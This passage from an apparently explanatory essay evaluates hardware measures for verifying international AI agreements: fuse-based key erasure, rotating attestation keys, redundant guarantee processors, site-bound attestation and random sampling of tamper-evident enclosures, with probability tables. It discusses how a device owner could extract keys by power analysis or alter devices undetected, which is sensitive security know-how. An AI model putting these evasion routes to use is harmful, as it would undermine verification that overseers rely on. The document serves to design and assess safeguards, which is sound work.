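To erase a key stored in fuses, a chip has to blow all the fuses that are still intact, because it can't restore the blown ones. ZeroRISC's *Tidying Up* describes how the company added this function to an open-source chip design. The chip blows the fuses a few at a time because each needs a lot of charge. Some never blow, but this matters little. If 10% of the fuses for a 256-bit secret stayed intact, an attacker would learn about 26 bits and still have 2^230 possibilities to try.

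A power cut halfway through the erasure is more serious, so ZeroRISC's design first sets a marker that makes the chip treat the secret as erased. But the marker wouldn't stop an attacker who read the remaining fuses with a microscope. ZeroRISC developed the function for chips at the end of their life, and tested it in simulation without proving it correct. For use against tampering, the enclosure would also need enough stored energy to finish the erasure.

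### Making a stolen key less useful

One approach is to replace keys often. DICE changes the attestation key with each firmware update, so compulsory updates every three months would cut off a thief who had copied only that key, even if nobody noticed the theft.

A device could go further by creating a new attestation key every day and certifying it with a long-term identity key. The identity key would then be the main target, but the device would use it only once a day. An attacker would need 27 years to collect 10,000 power measurements, unless restarts triggered extra signatures.

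Petrie and Aarne suggest another approach, which is to put guarantee processors from different makers in each device and compare their results. With three, two could outvote a faulty one. Suppose each has its own attestation key, and each key independently has a 10% chance of leaking. If the verifier requires two signatures, a thief has a 2.8% chance of getting enough keys. If it requires all three, the chance is 0.1%, but then one broken or sabotaged processor can block every report.

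The keys may not be independent, though. An owner who gets into the enclosure can reach all three processors. The processors would also all report the same false total if they relied on the same faulty sensor. Using several processors is therefore better protection against a maker's backdoor than against the owner.

Using three processors also makes secrecy harder. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that adding operators makes a false result easier to detect, but each operator that holds a secret is another place it can leak. If each processor has an independent 10% chance of leaking the owner's training data, the chance that at least one does is about 27%.

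A verifier can also require evidence that the device is at a known site. An ordinary Intel report doesn't provide this. According to the same essay, anyone with suitable hardware can run the start-up firmware that Google publishes and produce a report that appears to come from Google's data centre. Amazon's and Microsoft's systems each add their company's signature, and Intel's planned ownership statements would let other operators do the same.

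A treaty would need independent witnesses instead. *Proof of Cloud*, a project backed by several blockchain groups, sends people to check which machines a provider controls. When the essay appeared, only these human checks were in operation, while more automated checks and continuous monitoring were still planned. The essay's author doubted that checking every processor could work at scale.

Tying a report to a site doesn't make the key harder to extract, so the verifier has to trust whoever guards the site to prevent extraction. Treaty inspectors would therefore need their own seals or cameras that the owner can't control.

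### Inspecting a random sample

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors routinely check a random sample of tamper-evident enclosures. The sum is the same as for false devices on a register: if 1% of devices have alterations and inspectors check 300, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The size of the fleet hardly matters, so 300 inspections are about as effective for a million devices as for 100,000. But the number rises quickly if the owner needs to alter only a few:

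| Altered devices among 100,000 | Inspections for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

Sampling therefore works well against cheating that requires many devices, such as hiding 1% of a data centre's computation, but does little against an owner who needs only one stolen key to disguise the first stage of a training run.

These figures also assume that inspectors recognise an altered device when they see one. If they notice only half of the alterations, the chance of finding at least one altered device in 300 inspections falls from 95% to 78%, and they need about 600 inspections to restore it to 95%. If they notice one in ten, they need about 3,000.

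An owner who extracts a key by measuring the power supply from outside the enclosure may leave no trace for inspectors to find. Masking is most useful against this kind of attack. It may fail against attacks that require opening the enclosure, but those are the attacks against which inspections are most useful.

Inspectors should choose devices from a complete register and give the owner no time to replace them. They should also identify each device with a cryptographic challenge, since an owner can copy a serial number onto another device. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar check on manufacturing, in which auditors scan randomly selected chips and compare them with the published design.

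Repeating the inspections helps if alterations are permanent. If 0.1% of devices have detectable alterations, a single round of 300 inspections has a 26% chance of finding one, and four rounds in a year raise that to 70%. Repeated inspections suit verification. For enforcement, they can deter cheating but can't stop an owner willing to break the rules openly.

Each measure in this section replaces one assumption with another:

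| Measure | Assumption it replaces | Assumption it adds | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | The chip leaks nothing about its keys | The attacker sees few values at a time, and the noise is independent | Both, since enforcement across several chips also needs secret keys |
| Parfait's proof | The processor and compiler add no timing leaks | The proof tools are sound, and the finished chip matches the circuit design | Both |
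| PUF | Nobody can read a stored key while the power is off | Nobody can read the key while the device uses it | Verification |
| Erasure on tampering | Nobody can open the enclosure | The sensors and the erasure are faster than the attacker | Verification; enforcement too if the AI chip also stops working |
| Short-lived keys | An attestation key stays secret for years | The long-term secret stays safe | Verification |
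| Several guarantee processors | One particular processor is sound | The processors don't all fail together | Both |
| Site-bound attestation | The hardware can resist anyone who has it | Someone other than the owner secures the site | Verification |
| Register and inspections | No device has alterations | The sample is random, and inspectors recognise alterations | Verification |
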